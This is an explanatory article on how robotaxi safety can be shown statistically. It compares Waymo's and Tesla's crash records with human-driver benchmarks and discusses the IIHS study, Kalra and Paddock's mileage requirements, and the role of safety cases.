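In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was below the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the rule of three, with miles in place of trials. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, its death rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. That limit equals the US rate when n is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph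 would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A death during the test would increase the distance the cars must drive to show that they are no worse than human drivers, though it would not prove that they are worse. Proving that they are better takes much more driving.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human rate | 0 | 275 million |
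| The same | 1 | 435 million |
| The same | 2 | 578 million |
| A lower death rate, if the true rate is 20% lower | About 99 | 11 billion |
| A lower death rate, if the true rate is 5% lower | About 2,200 | 215 billion |

The last two rows come from another of Kalra and Paddock's formulas, in which H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's true rate:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing if it really is 20% safer. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths on average, and such a fleet would cause about 99. Over a much shorter distance, chance could easily hide a 20% difference or produce one when the fleet is no safer.

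Large improvements are easier to prove. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87% chance of having two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles, which is enough to pass. Injuries are also easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries.

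"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before releasing them. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human-driven vehicles would crash over the same distance in the same places.

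| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported hurt | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously hurt or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,020 for the benchmark, a difference far too large to be luck. But they had only three serious crashes, against a benchmark of about 58. A count of three is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count also omits any crash for which Waymo had not yet obtained the police report, and two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

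### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then make three adjustments.

A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 crashes per million miles would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

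The researchers also correct for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones, so the researchers raise the human injury-crash rate by dividing it by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. The 32% figure is a national estimate that may not fit each city, but the correction accounts for only a small part of the gap. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction.

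The third adjustment gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Dense parts of a city usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and a robotaxi service does much of its driving in dense areas.

Waymo's researchers published the benchmarks in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, in 2024. Two later papers in the same journal used them to assess Waymo's first 7.1 million and first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo also publishes its crash list and its mileage by area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

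### A check by the insurance institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, used a different method. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removed the robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

1. They took 1,692 reports that robotaxi companies had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents.
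2. They removed incidents that were not on public roads, were not real crashes or happened while a human was driving. This left 736.
3. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept the 159 for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe".
4. They compared Waymo's share of these with police records from the same urban areas. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

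Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Reweighting the human average to match the share of miles Waymo drove in each city barely changes the result.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes compared with Waymo's benchmark | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024, in the IIHS study |
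|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% fewer | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% fewer | Not studied |

The Austin result in the study rests on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate, so the result is almost no evidence either way. (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, puts the difference at 4%.)

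Part of the disagreement over San Francisco comes from the type of crash, because for injury crashes alone the IIHS study found a reduction of about 76% there. Waymo's human benchmark is also much higher, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported crashes explains about 40% of this gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including its suburbs, and is not weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives. Both methods find a reduction in San Francisco, but its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

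### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that no single system drove all those miles. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo has changed its software many times, as well as its vehicles and the cities where it operates. Waymo replies that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool different versions, and that recent miles make up most of its total.

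That reply is reasonable about Waymo's record so far, but it does not show whether the latest release is safe. Suppose a release stays in use for 30 million miles. At Waymo's overall rate, it would have 0.33 serious crashes on average. A release five times as dangerous would average about 1.7, but would still have a 19% chance of having none.

The record also covers only some kinds of driving. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show how Waymo's cars behave in closed freeway lanes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo can also pull its cars off the road during a storm, while the benchmark includes people who drove through it. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher,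 the benchmark may make its cars look less safe than they are. Nobody has published the mileage by time of day needed to check this.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car on the road, and newer cars have better safety equipment. To account for this, the reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human drivers in cars of all model years.

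The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. The average is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis make today's roads safer, but a careful driver is a harder standard to meet. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. If the human death rate used for comparison were 41% lower, the distance robotaxis would need to drive without a death would rise from 275 million miles to about 466 million. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver in other research, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

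Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever caused it, so fault matters less than it might seem. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in five more. But a car can contribute to a crash without being at fault, for example by braking when the driver behind does not expect it. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, and with just 13 such crashes, that reduction could be due to chance. The pattern is similar in Waymo's larger data set, where injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below.

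Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. But empty cars cannot explain most of the improvement, because airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and the number of crashes in which airbags opened also fell by 82%.

### Deaths, and hazards that rarely cause crashes

Waymo's mileage alone does not show that it has passed Kalra and Paddock's test, although its total is close to their 275 million miles. Their test uses a national death rate that includes freeway driving. Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

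In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. As a rough estimate, they would have had only 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. The study found no fatal crashes for robotaxis, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in at most one, that would show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than the human rate, but two would fall just short of that confidence level.

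Waymo has also tried to use simulation to estimate its software's effect on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and Waymo tested the software only on the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

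Robotaxis can also do harm in ways that human drivers seldom do. The miles Cruise had driven before its San Francisco crash gave little evidence of what its cars would do with a person underneath. A crash rate also leaves out harm and danger that don't involve a collision, such as when robotaxis block ambulances or pass stopped school buses. Philip Koopman wants proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake, and more miles on ordinary days wouldn't provide it.

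### Why Tesla's robotaxi record is hard to compare

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch the road. It began removing these safety monitors in January 2026. Several published figures describe its record, but they count different things.

| Period | Miles | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025, with monitors | About 500,000 | Crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA | 9 |
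| To July 2026, driverless | 380,000 | "Notable" incidents | 0 |
| To September 2026, driverless | Nearly 2 million | Crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA | 24 |
| To 18 October 2026, driverless | 3.1 million | People hurt in crashes where the robotaxi made first contact | 0 |

Jacobs (2026) reports the nine crashes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. That is one crash every 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or every 200,000 after allowing for unreported ones. The comparison is unfair to Tesla in two ways. First, companies must report some crashes that an ordinary driver would not. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the robotaxi crashes they studied were serious enough for a police report, though the share should be higher for Tesla because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June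 2025. Second, the 500,000-mile figure seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, an error that Waymo's researchers warn about. But Tesla's cars had monitors aboard to prevent crashes, and would probably have crashed more often without them.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's driverless cars had gone more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Yet a newsletter critical of Tesla found three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's data for May, June and July (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*), so "notable" evidently excludes minor crashes.

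The fleet had six to nine crashes in its first 380,000 driverless miles and 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million or so, which is a lower rate per mile. Motorhead argues that the cars are getting less safe because monthly crashes rose, to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster.

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises Tesla's own safety report, which claims zero injuries. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi stopped at a stop sign, and somebody went to hospital. Waymo's method would have counted it. With no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.97 per million miles, and with one it could be as high as 1.5. Both figures are below Tesla's estimate of 2.9 for human drivers, but neither shows whether Tesla's rate is higher or lower than Waymo's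 0.67.

Tesla's service is also less demanding. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the cars stay off freeways and that their median speed in 43 crash reports was about 1 mph. Some reports do not concern the driving software. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car, and no Waymo or Zoox report describes such a crash. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that a human was supervising in four of the eight reported crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi.

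Better reporting would solve part of the problem. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring them to report miles by month and place, and whether a human was supervising. Even then, Tesla's driverless mileage would be too small to reveal much about serious injuries. At their average rate, Waymo's cars would have about a 3% chance of a serious crash over the same distance.

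### The safety case

Developers cannot answer every safety question with mileage, so they also use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how it decides that its cars can drive on public roads without a human driver. The main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Before releasing the system, engineers divide this claim into smaller ones about particular hazards, set a standard for each, and gather evidence that the system meets it.

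Dark traffic signals are a good example. An outline of the argument might look like this.

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognises a dark signal | Labelled recordings |
| It takes its turn safely | Simulation with reactive agents, then trials on a track |
| Remote staff can answer when hundreds of cars ask for help at once | Simulation of the whole fleet, and a drill with the real staff |
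| A stalled car does not hold up an ambulance for long | Drills with the emergency services |

The table shows why a safety case can reveal a problem that millions of miles of driving do not. An engineer who had to support the third claim with evidence might have learned before the San Francisco power cut that so many requests would cause a backlog.

But a safety case does not help if nobody thinks to include the third claim. Its standard can also be too low, such as only requiring the cars to do better than human drivers around school buses. The quality of the evidence also depends on the quality of the tests, including accelerated tests in simulation, which need an accurate model of traffic.

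Waymo uses its crash record to check its safety case after deployment. On ordinary streets, its cars have so far crashed much less often than human drivers, which supports the process Waymo used to approve them. The record gives less support to a software release that changes how the cars behave, or to a move onto freeways, because Waymo starts with almost no miles on the new software or the new roads.
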